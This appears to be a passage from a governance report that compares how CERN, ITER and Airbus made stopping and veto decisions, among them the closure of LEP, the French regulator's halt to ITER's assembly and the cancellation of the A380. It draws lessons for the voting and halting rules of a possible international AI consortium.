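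The fastest monitors detect a problem in 40 microseconds. The beams are out within three more turns of the ring, or about 267 microseconds. The fastest failure the designers expected in a circulating beam would take about ten turns, or 890 microseconds, to cause damage. Some faults, such as those during injection, take effect in less than three turns, and the engineers rely on absorbers already in the beam's path to protect against these.

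Any one of many inputs can trigger this halt. In the earlier example of seven partners, the same rule stopped half of all safe systems. The LHC can tolerate it because the monitors are far more reliable than those partners, and a false alarm only stops work for the hours needed to refill the ring. Apollonio and colleagues expected an upgraded interlock to cause no more than one needless dump a year through its own faults. Engineers must still choose how sensitive to make the monitors, since stricter limits protect the equipment but reduce running time. The permission rule also applies to restarts, so operators cannot inject a new beam until every required signal is back.

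An automatic stop covers only the failures its designers thought of. On 19 September 2008, nine days after the first beam went all the way round the collider, an electrical connection between two magnets failed, and repairs kept the machine off for 14 months. The protection system had not monitored such connections closely enough, and engineers added new detectors before the restart. An automatic stop for an AI system would probably be harder to design, because its designers have no measure of danger as direct as a count of stray protons.

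### Closing LEP

CERN dug the LHC's tunnel for an earlier machine, the Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP), which it planned to close in September 2000. That summer one of LEP's experiments recorded a few collisions that might have produced the Higgs boson, the last undiscovered particle in the standard theory of particle physics. Managers extended the run by about six weeks, and towards the end of October a second experiment reported another such collision.

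The evidence had reached 2.9 sigma, according to records of the laboratory's LEP committee (CERN, 2000). Chance alone would produce such an excess roughly once in 500 tries, and physicists usually require five sigma before they claim a discovery. The committee heard that a run in 2001 should reach about 5.3 sigma if the particle was real, but LHC construction was about to reach the tunnel. In *Higgs10*, Luciano Maiani and Roger Cashmore, who were Director-General and research director at the time, recall estimating that another year would cost 120 million Swiss francs in running costs and penalties to contractors (Maiani and Cashmore, 2022).

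Three advisory committees considered the question between 3 and 7 November, and none reached a consensus. According to the New York Times article *Far From Florida, a Cliffhanger Recount in Physics*, a LEP physicist had heard that the most influential committee split nine to nine with one abstention, but CERN would not confirm this. Maiani had already made up his mind by 4 November, the day after the first committee gave its verdict. He wrote to the chair of another committee that day that he did not want to reach September 2001 with a stronger but still inconclusive signal, worse finances and a delayed LHC, and that "I am not going to go this way." He announced the closure on 8 November.

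Many physicists were furious. Physics World's *CERN split over collider closure* (2000) reported that LEP researchers complained Maiani had given no convincing scientific reasons. A petition against the closure gathered 1,400 signatures, according to Swissinfo. The researchers hoped that the member states would overrule him. On 17 November a committee of the Council noted that the scientists were divided and backed the director "in the absence of a consensus to change the existing programme", as quoted in CERN Courier's *The final curtain falls on LEP* (2001).

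CERN already planned to close LEP, so the default favoured Maiani. His opponents needed a majority for an extension. They also needed money that nobody had budgeted for, and budgets require approval from two-thirds of the states voting. Maiani's influence came partly from his office and partly from a closing date that CERN had set before anyone saw a hint of the Higgs.

The LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012, at a mass beyond LEP's reach, so the extra year would not have produced the discovery. Nobody could have known that in 2000. Maiani based his case on cost and on the LHC being the better machine to settle the question.

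### Ending cooperation with Russia

Russia was an observer at CERN and never a member, so its delegates could attend Council meetings but not vote. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked with the laboratory. The Council's decisions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 concerned this partnership, and the collider kept running.

The CERN Council first acted 12 days after Russia invaded Ukraine. In an extraordinary session on 8 March 2022, under a rule requiring two-thirds of all members, it suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with the country (CERN, 2022). Later that month, the Council halted joint events and stopped accepting new people from Russian institutes, but scientists already working at CERN could stay.

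Ending the existing collaborations was harder. CERN's agreement with Russia ran until late 2024 and would then renew automatically for another five years unless either side gave at least six months' notice. In June 2022 the Council adopted CERN's *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), a resolution declaring that the Council intended to let the agreement expire. The Council remained free to reconsider if the situation in Ukraine changed.

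Governments then spent months considering the consequences. According to The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024), which relies mainly on anonymous sources, CERN's management told them in August 2023 that 55 of the roughly 850 Russian and Belarusian scientists still involved were critical to running the LHC, and in October the Council postponed its decision to December. CERN does not publish its votes, but the outlet reported that 17 states voted in a secret ballot on 15 December to end the cooperation, while Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. Nobody voted against the proposal, but it needed 16 votes, so it would have failed if two more states had abstained.

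Cooperation with Russia ended on 30 November 2024. According to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024), CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and equipment worth 50 million, and about 90 scientists found posts with institutes elsewhere that allowed them to stay. Much of the 33 months was therefore a notice period that the Council chose, partly to train replacements and help people who could not safely go home.

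The Council never had enough votes to end its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow. A CERN spokesperson told Swissinfo that the institute was treated differently because it is formally an intergovernmental organisation, like CERN. Critics replied that Russia supplies nearly 80% of its budget. According to T-invariant's *Window to the West* (2024), a first attempt to end the agreement failed in March 2024 because Germany abstained. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that 13 of the 23 members voted to end it in June, a majority but three votes short of the number required. The official record of CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024) states only that the Council decided not to terminate the agreement.

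If the agreement had lapsed unless two-thirds of the members renewed it, the same 13 states could easily have blocked renewal. The restrictions of March 2022 also stayed in force, so the institute cannot start new projects with CERN or send new people. A vote to lift them would presumably have failed too, since 13 states wanted to go further. In veto player theory, this partial suspension lies in the Council's core, because neither side has the votes to change it.

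All this was simpler because Russia had no vote. The Council can exclude a full member only for failing to meet its obligations under the Convention, and it is far from clear that invading another country would count as such a failure.

### Outsiders who tried to stop the collider

Before the LHC started in September 2008, some people feared that its collisions could create microscopic black holes or an exotic form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Safety reviews that CERN commissioned in 2003 and 2008 both concluded that the collisions posed no danger, mainly because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without such effects. The Council and its scientific advisers endorsed the findings. Most of the five physicists who wrote the second review worked at CERN, so critics could reasonably object that the laboratory was judging its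 own machine, but independent physicists also concluded that the collisions were safe.

In March 2008 two of the critics, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, also asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the collider until further safety studies were complete. They argued that the United States' $531 million contribution brought the collider under an American law that requires environmental reviews of major federal actions. The judge dismissed the case that September, finding that paying a small share of the cost, without control over the project, did not make the collider a major federal action. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It noted that the United States was only an observer at CERN and had no control over its operations, so an order against the American government would not have stopped the collider.

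In August 2008 another group filed a complaint against CERN's member states at the European Court of Human Rights, which refused within days to order an emergency halt. In Germany a woman asked the courts to make her government act against the experiments. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected her complaint in 2010 because she had not given a coherent account of how the harm could occur. It held that the size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from giving one.

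The American courts found that the defendants within their reach could not stop the collider, and did not rule on whether it was safe. Suing CERN in Switzerland or France would have been no easier, because its agreements with both countries give it immunity from their courts. Member governments could still have acted through the Council, but nobody outside could force a halt. That protected CERN from weak claims and would also have protected it from a sound one. Founders of an AI consortium who copy these immunities would need to give some independent body the power to stop the system, or accept that the partners will be the only judges of its safety.

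### Rules, similar members and low stakes

CERN's members may have accepted majority voting because they already had much in common, so the voting rules alone may not explain its speed. Scholars of international organisations expect groups of similar and richer states to settle for lower voting thresholds, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review. Technical bodies also adopted majority voting early, because their tasks were narrow and their delegates were often experts, who accepted being outvoted more readily than diplomats did. CERN is both a technical body and a group of similar, richer states. Its Council also tries to get as close to unanimity as it can, as CERN's *Our Governance* explains, so the formal majority is often only a fallback.

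If every member had held a veto, LEP would still have closed, and with more certainty, because a single government could have blocked the extension. The beam interlock would work as it does now, provided the members had agreed to build it. Only the break with Russia would have been in doubt, because six states withheld their support. A rule requiring every state to vote yes would have kept the cooperation going, while a unanimity rule that ignored abstentions would have let it end.

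The stakes probably mattered more in the LEP case. Closing the collider disappointed hundreds of physicists, but no government lost a weapon, a market or an advantage over its rivals. CERN does no military work and must make its results public, so a member has little reason to fear that a halt will leave it behind. Owners of an AI system that companies sell and armies use would have much stronger reasons to resist a halt, whatever the voting rule. A "CERN for AI", as some proposals call it, could easily copy the one-state-one-vote Council, but its members would have to accept being outvoted on something they care about far more than another year of running a collider.

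## ITER: unanimous partners and a national regulator that could stop the work

Because of CERN's immunities, no outside body could stop its collider. The governments behind ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, also gave their organisation immunities but required it to obey French safety law. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator used that law to block the reactor's assembly, which the members wanted to continue.

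ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped steel chamber in which magnets hold hydrogen at more than 100 million degrees Celsius, hot enough for its nuclei to fuse and release energy. Its builders hope to get 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. ITER's seven members are China, the European Union (through Euratom, its nuclear energy community), India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Europe pays 45.6% of the construction cost and each of the others 9.1%, according to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026). The members contribute mostly in kind, by delivering magnets, buildings and other parts. Each member buys these through its own agency, which has its own staff, budget and contracts.

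### What needs everyone's consent

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets out the members' rules. A Council of all seven members normally meets twice a year. It needs unanimity to appoint or replace the Director-General, set the total budget, change how members share the cost, admit a member or recommend an amendment to the Agreement. The same rule covers any further powers the Council may need that the Agreement does not list, so a decision nobody foresaw in 2006 probably needs every member's consent too.

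On other matters, such as the annual budget and updates to the project plan, the members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, hold a vote weighted by their contributions. Forethought puts the weights at roughly 45% for Europe and 10% for each of the others. Under the Agreement, the Council's rules of procedure set the majority required. If that were a simple majority, Europe could win with the support of any one other member.

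The ITER Agreement has no separate procedure for suspending work. A pause of several months would presumably count as a change to the project plan, which the Council can decide by weighted vote. A pause long enough to raise the total budget would need unanimity, and restarting might too.

| Way of stopping | Who can do it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the Agreement early | All seven members together | They must leave enough time and money to shut the plant down |
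| Letting the Agreement lapse in October 2042 | Any one member, by refusing an extension | The Council must decide by October 2036 |
| Leaving the project | Any member except Europe, the host | The member still owes its share of construction |
| Refusing approval for a stage of the work | The French nuclear regulator | The grounds must lie in French safety law |

Members have been able to leave ITER since October 2017, but leaving saves little money. A member that leaves once the reactor is running also owes its share of the cost of dismantling it. A dissatisfied government may do better to stay and pay less than it promised. ENR's *ITER magnet milestone tests fusion's construction supply chain* reports that the Trump administration's budget request for 2026 proposed cutting the American contribution while the administration reassessed ITER's place in its fusion strategy.

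Years of delay have given each ITER member a veto over continuing the project. The Agreement runs for 35 years, until 2042, and reserves the last five for shutting the plant down unless France accepts a shorter period, so experiments would have to end around October 2037. When construction began, ITER planned to start operating in 2018, which would have left almost two decades for research. Under the current schedule, it will first use its full fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen (deuterium and tritium), in 2039 and reach its main power target in 2044. ITER will therefore close before it achieves its purpose unless all seven governments agree to an extension, which can last ten years at most. The expiry date is an example of the reversed default described in the earlier section on stopping rules.

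### Slow decisions and the reforms of 2015

The Council must appoint an independent assessor every two years to examine ITER's management. The 2013 assessment, led by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, became the best known because it was so critical. Madia's team found that decisions were slow and responsibility for them was unclear. The team's eleven recommendations included simplifying the bureaucracy, aligning the interests of the central organisation with those of the seven agencies, building a stronger nuclear safety culture and replacing the Director-General sooner than planned.

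The Council's unanimity rule explains only part of this slowness, since most engineering decisions never needed a Council vote. If the central team changed the design of one part, an agency on another continent might have to rewrite a contract and pay more. That agency had good reason to resist, and the Director-General could not order it to comply. In practice, each agency held a veto over changes to its own parts.

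Bernard Bigot, who became Director-General in 2015, set up a board with the heads of the seven agencies, put staff from both sides into joint teams and obtained a reserve fund to pay for design changes. The fund compensated agencies that would otherwise have lost money by agreeing, a kind of payment that basic veto player theory leaves out. Members could also trade work, and in 2016 South Korea took over two of the vessel's nine sectors from Europe, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The reforms made design disputes easier to settle but did not change the Agreement's list of unanimous decisions or who could block a new budget.

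### The regulator's refusal

France authorised ITER as a nuclear installation in November 2012. A year later the French nuclear safety regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), attached hold points, which are stages of the work that ITER may not pass without approval. One covers the assembly of the reactor, which in practice meant welding together the first two sectors of the vessel. ITER's engineers regard that step as irreversible.

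The ITER Organization applied for approval on 1 February 2021, and ASN had one year to decide. On 25 January 2022, ASN (2022) wrote to the Director-General that assembly could not begin.

Some of the regulator's reasons concerned radiation. ITER now expected more neutrons over the reactor's life than the plant's design limit. Its radiation maps did not show that workers would be safe, partly because the maps did not properly account for materials that neutrons make radioactive. ITER also had not worked out the consequences of its uncertainty about how much radioactive material an accident could release.

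Other problems concerned weight. The reactor stands on a reinforced concrete slab 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and more than 1.5 metres thick. ITER had not finished designing the radiation shields, so nobody could calculate how much the slab would have to carry. Thicker shields would protect workers better but put more weight on the slab. ITER's computer model also left out recent design changes and the most severe earthquake that ASN wanted ITER to consider. The slab had already come away from some of its earthquake bearings.

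The first two sectors also had the wrong dimensions, so ASN could not be sure that the planned welding and inspection methods would work. It urged ITER to do nothing to the sectors that would be hard to reverse and to have the whole design reviewed, preferably with outside experts, before applying again.

ITER played down the refusal in public. Perrier (2022), who headed its safety and quality department, presented the refusal in *Tokamak assembly hold point* as a normal part of licensing that had not affected the schedule. Perrier described the errors in the sectors as limited and promised key answers by the middle of the year. ITER hoped to provide them all by the end of April, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator*. Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* (2022) described the same events as a halt to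 construction of the vessel.

Work that the hold point did not cover continued. In May 2022 ITER lowered the first sector into the reactor pit, since a crane could still lift it out. ITER had to remove the sector the following year.

### Repairs and a new schedule

Engineers had meanwhile found a second fault. About 23 kilometres of cooling pipe run across the thermal shields, panels that protect the reactor's very cold magnets from heat, according to Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays* (2022). Chlorine residues from manufacturing had corroded and cracked some of the pipes. ITER had considered correcting the sector's dimensions in the pit, but replacing the pipes meant taking the whole module apart. "We have no other solution but to remove it", Pietro Barabaschi, the new Director-General, said in World Nuclear News' *Defects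 found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*.

ITER itself then put the assembly of the vessel on hold, so from late 2022 there were two halts, one by the regulator and one by the project. Lifting only one would not have restarted the work. In its report for 2022, ASN complained of "a lack of safety culture" in how ITER had handled some manufacturing faults, including the misshapen sectors. Madia's team had recommended improving ITER's safety culture nine years earlier.

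Welders added metal to the edges of the sectors, and machines cut them back to the right shape. Some gaps had been as wide as two centimetres, according to NEI Magazine, so the errors were more serious than ITER's February 2022 description suggests. Workers also replaced the cooling pipes with more corrosion-resistant steel ones. Assembly restarted in September 2024, 32 months after the regulator's letter, and ITER lowered the first repaired module into the pit on 10 April 2025 (ITER Organization, 2025). The seventh of nine followed on 25 and 26 November 2026 (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026), and the last two should be in place by mid-2027.

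ITER used the pause to redesign parts of the machine. It replaced the inner wall's beryllium, a toxic metal, with tungsten, and it proposed to prove the reactor's safety in stages as experiments become more demanding. Under the old schedule, ITER was to run a first, low-power test in December 2025 and start using the full fuel mixture in 2035. The 2024 schedule drops the early test, starts research in 2034 and delays use of the full mixture to 2039. NEI Magazine cites a European Court of Auditors estimate that the European Union alone will have to pay another €4.2 billion.

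ASN was only partly responsible for this. The pandemic had already delayed deliveries, inflation raised prices, and the cracked pipes would have needed repairs even if the regulator had approved everything. Even without ASN's refusal, engineers might have found the cracks before welding the faulty parts together, because the second module was still months from completion.

The hold point remained in place after the repairs. At the end of 2025, nearly four years after the refusal, the welding still needed approval from ASNR, the regulator that had replaced ASN that year, and ITER planned to apply in 2026. Barabaschi (2025) reports in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* that the application rests on two sets of documents. ITER had submitted the set on radiation and the reactor's supports, and had scheduled the set on the vessel for 2026.

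ITER has also changed the order of assembly. It will now put all nine sectors in the pit before welding them together, rather than welding the first two and adding the others later. Most of the heavy lifting can therefore go ahead without the regulator's approval. But a refusal would now be more awkward, because nine modules of about 1,100 tonnes each would already be in the pit. A hold point is most effective when little money depends on passing it, and each module ITER installs beforehand increases the pressure on the regulator to approve.

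The regulator has also made concessions. In April 2026 it exempted the vacuum vessel from French and European pressure equipment rules, which lawmakers had written with conventional nuclear reactors in mind (Nuclear News, *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation*, 2026). The vessel remains subject to nuclear safety law.

### A veto from outside the Council

A count of veto players based on ITER's voting rules would include its seven members, none of which was trying to stop the assembly, but would miss ASN, the French nuclear regulator, which had no seat or vote. The members could not win ASN over with a contract or a share of the budget, as they might have done with one another.

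The members could not easily remove the regulator's power either. The Agreement binds the ITER Organization to French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing, and the immunities it grants the organization do not weaken this duty. Changing these terms would require the consent of all seven members. Even an ordinary Council decision on safety and licensing needs Europe's agreement. In veto player theory, the regulator's authority is in the Council's core as long as any member wants to keep it.

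ASN's power to stop the work came largely from the default, which barred ITER from welding until the regulator approved. ASN needed only to find that ITER had not yet shown the reactor to be safe, not to prove that it was dangerous. If ITER had been free to weld unless the regulator objected within a year, every gap in ITER's documents would have made an objection harder to justify. ASN could also take 51 weeks to answer without putting anyone at risk, because ITER could not weld in the meantime.

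The French nuclear regulator, ASN, has a limited veto. It can judge whether the plant is safe but not whether it is worth the money, and its authority over the installation did not stop factories in Korea or Japan from making more parts. ASN also relies on information from ITER, which it stressed in 2022 had to be provided promptly and fully. It noted an improvement only in its report for 2024.

An AI consortium could copy the arrangement by naming irreversible steps that need a regulator's approval, such as sending the finished model's weights to each partner. The host state's regulator would have to approve the transfer beforehand, because it has no power over copies abroad.

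### Why Russia stayed

Russia is still a full member of ITER, whereas CERN ended its cooperation with Russia 33 months after the invasion of Ukraine. The ITER Agreement has no procedure for expelling a member. Russia would have to ratify any amendment adding one, and would also have to consent to dissolving ITER and founding it again without Russia. The other six members cannot leave together, because Europe has no right to withdraw and the reactor is in France. General treaty law offers a remedy against a party that seriously breaches an agreement, but it is hard to argue that the invasion breached a treaty about fusion research, and Russia has kept delivering its parts for the reactor.

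The parts Russia supplies are a second obstacle. Russia made one of the six largest ring-shaped magnets and some of the superconducting cable for others. It is also responsible for components of the reactor's exhaust system, some of the vessel's upper ports, and gyrotrons, which heat the fuel with microwaves. One member can make another's parts, as Korea did when it took over two European sectors, but the Council may reassign work only if the members concerned consent, so Russia could refuse.

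Cooperation has continued with few visible changes. ITER's auditors examined the Russian agency remotely in July 2025, but this was not necessarily a response to the war, since they also audited the European and Indian agencies remotely that year. They travelled to China, Japan, South Korea and the United States. In November 2025 all seven members signed a new joint policy on safety and quality, according to the ITER Organization.

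Unanimity and contributions in kind made expulsion nearly impossible, but they do not fully explain why Russia stayed. The 2024 schedule requires much more heating, and Barabaschi reports that ITER is buying 40 to 48 gyrotrons from Japan and Russia beyond what the members originally promised. ITER has therefore chosen to rely on Russia for more equipment than it had to.

ITER's members also disagree about the war more than CERN's do. Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea have imposed sanctions on Russia, while China and India have not. If ITER could expel a member and governments voted along those lines, four votes out of seven would fall short of the two-thirds majority that CERN requires. With votes weighted by contribution, the same four members would have about 73%, enough to expel Russia, although China and India might then reconsider their own membership.

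A supplier's leverage over the project weakens as its parts arrive. The United States delivered the last pieces of ITER's central magnet in 2025, so it can no longer delay the reactor by withholding them. Russia still has equipment to deliver. In an AI consortium, a partner that contributes chips would lose this leverage once they were installed, but a partner that supplies electricity could stop the machines at any time.

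## Airbus: what changed when governments gave up vetoes

Governments gave up their vetoes at Airbus, the European aircraft maker, in 2013, whereas ITER's members still hold their original ones. Airbus kept most of its factories, products and national partners, which allows a before-and-after comparison. The comparison is imperfect because the market and the decisions Airbus faced also changed.

### National companies and a unanimity rule

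Airbus began in December 1970 as a groupement d'intérêt économique (GIE), a French legal form in which separate companies run a joint business and are all liable for its debts. Aérospatiale of France and Deutsche Airbus of Germany each held half. Spain's CASA joined in 1972 and British Aerospace in 1979. The French and German companies then held 37.9% each, British Aerospace 20% and CASA 4.2%.

The GIE planned and sold the aircraft, and its owners built them. No aircraft could be finished without parts from all four countries. According to the company history *G.I.E. Airbus Industrie*, the Germans made most of the fuselage, the British the wings and the Spanish the horizontal tail, while the French made the cockpit and assembled everything in Toulouse.

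Strategic decisions needed every partner's consent. Georges Ville, the GIE's finance director for more than a decade, maintains in IRSEM's *Les programmes Airbus* (2025) that this rule never blocked a decision. Ville helped write the founding texts and admits that the experience marked him. But his account of the A320, later the company's most successful aircraft, suggests that vetoes can have a large effect before anybody votes.

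The partners agreed in 1977 to develop a 150-seat aircraft together but launched it only in March 1984. France wanted the aircraft, but Lufthansa preferred Boeing's 737, the German minister responsible opposed spending more public money on airliners, and Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain was reluctant. Governments lent the partners the money for development, so any of them could hold up a launch by refusing to lend, even though none was a member of the GIE. The companies also argued over how to divide the work. The French and Germans both wanted to make the wing, and the British wanted final assembly. Germany dropped its opposition in late 1983, and Britain agreed in January 1984 to lend £250 million.

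The A320 faced other obstacles besides vetoes. The engine was too weak, the designers were busy with two other aircraft, and airlines did not commit to buying the first fifty until early 1984. These problems eased at about the same time as the governments' objections, so it is hard to tell which of them delayed the launch. By the time the A320 entered service in 1988, airlines were flying 500 of the competing Boeing 737-300s.

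Partners sometimes demanded something in return for their consent. In 1978 France's transport minister would let British Aerospace join only if British Airways ordered Airbus aircraft. British Airways bought Boeings instead, and the British and German governments rescued the deal with an order from another British airline, Laker, for ten Airbus aircraft. Laker went bankrupt in 1982. The French company Aérospatiale had helped guarantee Laker's financing, so it paid for part of the concession its government had won.

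Once the partners had launched an Airbus aircraft, stopping was supposed to be as hard as starting, so the default was to carry on. An official quoted in *G.I.E. Airbus Industrie* contrasted this with Concorde, where nothing could happen without unanimous agreement: "With the Airbus, they all had to be unanimous to stop us."

One partner could still slow the work. In 1977, after Airbus had won a single order in 18 months, the German side cut the production rate without the other partners' agreement. Orders recovered to 69 aircraft in 1978 and 119 in 1979, but the factories did not reach their target of four a month until 1982, when demand was falling again. Ville lists the cut among the German decisions that harmed the partnership. It must have looked more sensible at the time, because Airbus had faced the prospect of 16 unsold aircraft at the end of 1976.

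### Two chief executives and the A380's wiring

Replacing the GIE took 12 years. A panel appointed by the four governments recommended a single company in 1988, and a second study made the same recommendation in 1992. The executive committee then began taking most operational decisions by majority, so some vetoes disappeared long before 2013. In January 1997 the partners signed an agreement to form a company, as the Los Angeles Times' *Airbus to Restructure Into Independent Firm* reported, but Ville considers the text too ambiguous to be useful.

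The change came only after the French, German and Spanish partners merged in 2000 into the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS). EADS owned 80% of the new Airbus company, and BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, owned the other 20% until EADS bought it out in October 2006.

The merger reduced the number of companies but kept the balance between France and Germany. EADS had two chairmen and two chief executives, one from each country. A 2007 report by the French Senate describes a board of eleven, with five directors chosen by the French shareholders, five by the German carmaker DaimlerChrysler and one Spaniard. Decisions required seven votes, so that the Spanish director could not break a tie between the two groups. Either group could block a proposal by voting together against it.

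The governments' positions were less symmetrical. France held 15% of the shares through a holding company, while Germany held none and relied on DaimlerChrysler. The journalist Andrew Doyle reported in 2000 that the French government could veto large acquisitions, capital increases, alliances and changes of ownership. But it had no director of its own, and the senators complained that it had little say in the group's strategy.

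Nationality even determined who reported to whom. The head of Airbus reported to whichever EADS chief executive came from the other country, according to an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*.

This structure had to deal with the wiring of the A380, a double-decker airliner with about 530 kilometres of cable. Engineers in Hamburg had not mastered their three-dimensional design software well enough to keep up with changes to the aircraft. The resulting mismatches became apparent only during assembly in Toulouse, and workers had to take some aircraft apart and rewire them by hand. In June 2005 Airbus expected to deliver 31 A380s by the end of 2007. A year later it expected to deliver 13, and by October 2006 it expected to deliver one. Testimony to the French National Assembly put the cost at €6.3 billion in cash between 2006 and 2010.

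No director vetoed a repair under the two-headed management. Noël Forgeard, who had run Airbus until 2005, told French senators that managers had trusted the proposed fixes too much and misjudged the delay. Arnaud Lagardère, one of the two chairmen, said that Forgeard had been too busy trying to replace Philippe Camus, the French chief executive of EADS. Forgeard was also French, so a count of national vetoes would not predict their quarrel. The Senate concluded that governance was only part of the cause, since other EADS programmes had the same owners and no such trouble. It also found that Airbus had too much autonomy from its parent company and that its internal controls were seriously deficient.

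National vetoes did more damage afterwards. FlightGlobal reported that France and Germany could not agree on which Airbus plants to close, and that Christian Streiff, the outsider meant to restructure the company, left after 100 days. Louis Gallois took over Airbus in October 2006 while remaining one of EADS's two chief executives (Airbus, 2006).

Nine months later the shareholders settled on one chairman and one chief executive. EADS (2007) announced that its board would decide most matters by simple majority and that the chief executive could approve investments below €350 million alone. Directors for both the French shareholders and DaimlerChrysler still had to approve major strategic decisions and the top appointments. HeraldNet's *EADS drops power sharing* (2007) reported that the top posts would also alternate between countries every five years.

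### The merger that three governments had to approve

In 2012 EADS tried to merge with BAE Systems, by then mainly a defence company. The merged company would have been the largest aerospace and defence group in the world, with EADS shareholders owning 60%. The two managements drew up the plan in the spring and had an agreement in principle from the British, French and German governments in July, according to IndustryWeek's *Failed EADS-BAE Merger*. The press found out in mid-September. Under British takeover rules, the companies then had until 10 October to declare their intentions.

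Britain wanted France and Germany to limit their influence over the merged group, to protect BAE's business with the Pentagon (RNZ's *BAE, EADS call off merger*, 2012). France and Germany would not reduce their stakes enough. Germany also feared that the merger would hurt its Eurofighter plants, and it wanted the headquarters in Germany, although Tom Enders, EADS's chief executive, had already chosen Toulouse.

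France and Britain made some progress towards a compromise, but every proposal drew an objection from one of the three governments, according to *Angela Merkel blamed for collapse of £28bn BAE-EADS merger*. In veto player terms, the winset was empty. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, told the French president by telephone that she would not agree, and BAE and EADS gave up the merger on 10 October. EADS executives complained that Germany never explained its refusal.

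Merkel may have ended a deal that was already in trouble. BAE's largest shareholder did not support it (AINonline, *Political Miscalculation Scuppers EADS-BAE Merger*, 2012), and London and Paris still had differences to settle. Because the companies would stay separate unless everyone agreed, Germany could block the merger without persuading anyone, by withholding its agreement until the deadline.

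### What governments gave up and what they kept

Eight weeks later the same governments agreed to give up their vetoes. The deal, which EADS (2012) announced on 5 December, ended the shareholder pact of 2000. France and Germany would each hold about 12% of the shares and Spain about 4%, and the company's articles would bar shareholders from exceeding 15%. At least eight of the twelve directors would be independent, and no shareholder or group of directors would have a veto. Australian Aviation's *EADS approves corporate overhaul* (2013) reports that shareholders approved the changes in March 2013 and that the company's leaders called the result "emancipation" from political influence.

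Germany gave up its veto while acquiring shares on this scale for the first time. Daimler wanted to sell, and a German state bank bought part of its holding. The three countries' combined state interests fell from about half of the company to just under 30%, CBS News' *German government to take stake in plane maker EADS* reported.

France and Germany kept control of the most sensitive work. EADS would place certain military assets in a separate "national defence company" for each country. Each government had to consent to three outside directors of its own defence company, two of whom would also sit on the main EADS board. An AI consortium could use a similar arrangement to keep model weights or military versions under government control while a commercial board ran everything else.

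The three states also protected the reform. A government can no longer block a strategic decision alone, but if any one of the three asks, all of them will vote their shares against changes to some of the new governance rules under which the board decides.

### Ending the A380

In January 2018 the airline Emirates, by far the A380's biggest customer, signed a preliminary agreement to buy up to 36 more. Early in 2019 Airbus, as the whole EADS group was by then called, confirmed that it was discussing the contract with Emirates. On 14 February it announced that A380 deliveries would end in 2021 (Business Traveler USA's *Airbus Confirms It Will Stop Building the A380*, 2019).

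Emirates had cut its total A380 order from 162 aircraft to 123 and ordered 70 smaller Airbus aircraft instead. Only 14 of its A380s remained to be delivered, and other airlines had no substantial orders outstanding. "We have no substantial A380 backlog and hence no basis to sustain production", Enders said in Airbus's announcement (2019). Katz and Kammel (2019), in *Airbus Ends Production of A380 Superjumbo After Emirates Rethinks Order*, called the A380 a prestige project that had won over politicians but never enough airlines.

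Under Airbus's board rules for 2018, reproduced by FinancialReports, most decisions needed a simple majority of the twelve directors and some needed eight votes, so no director had a veto. Governments could lobby the company or vote their shares at a general meeting, but they could not block a decision by withholding consent. They had money at stake, since Airbus repaid government development loans only once an aircraft became profitable.

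Although Emirates had no seat on Airbus's board, it had more power over the A380 than any government did, because it could withhold the orders that kept the production line open.

### How much the vetoes mattered

| Decision | Who could block it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Launching the A320 | Each partner, and the governments lending the money | About 7 years |
| Simplifying the management after the wiring crisis | French and German shareholders | 9 months from Streiff's departure |
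| Merging with BAE | Three governments and both companies | Collapsed about 4 weeks after the news broke |
| Agreeing to end the shareholder pact | Three governments and the main industrial shareholders | 8 weeks from the merger's collapse |
| Ending the A380 | Six of the twelve directors, or five if the decision needed eight votes | A few weeks from confirmed talks |

Speed alone is poor evidence that removing vetoes helped. The merger collapsed quickly because a single refusal was enough to end it. The agreement to end the pact needed everyone's consent but took only eight weeks. The number of veto players had not fallen, but by then they wanted compatible things. Daimler and the French group Lagardère wanted to sell shares, Germany wanted a stake equal to France's, and the failed merger had shown how awkward the old arrangement was.

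Market pressure explains much of the A380 decision. An aircraft without buyers is hard to keep building under any voting rule, and the old GIE had ended production of its first model, the A300B, when it stopped selling. Ville dates that decision to 1982 in one passage and 1984 in another, and the last aircraft left the line in 1984. The partners had newer models to build by then, just as Airbus had 70 other aircraft to build for Emirates in 2019. The A380 would probably have ended under a unanimity rule too, perhaps after an argument about which factories should get the replacement work.

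The choice of chief executive explains less than the reform does, because Enders led the company both in 2012, when governments stopped the merger, and in 2019. But he also pushed for the company's independence, so the effects of his leadership and the reform are hard to separate completely.

The difference in stakes is a more serious problem for the comparison. The merger would have affected control of defence companies, relations with the Pentagon and the site of a headquarters. The A380 was a civil aircraft that few airlines wanted. France and Germany might not have used a veto to save it even if they had kept one, so its cancellation cannot show what losing the veto changed.

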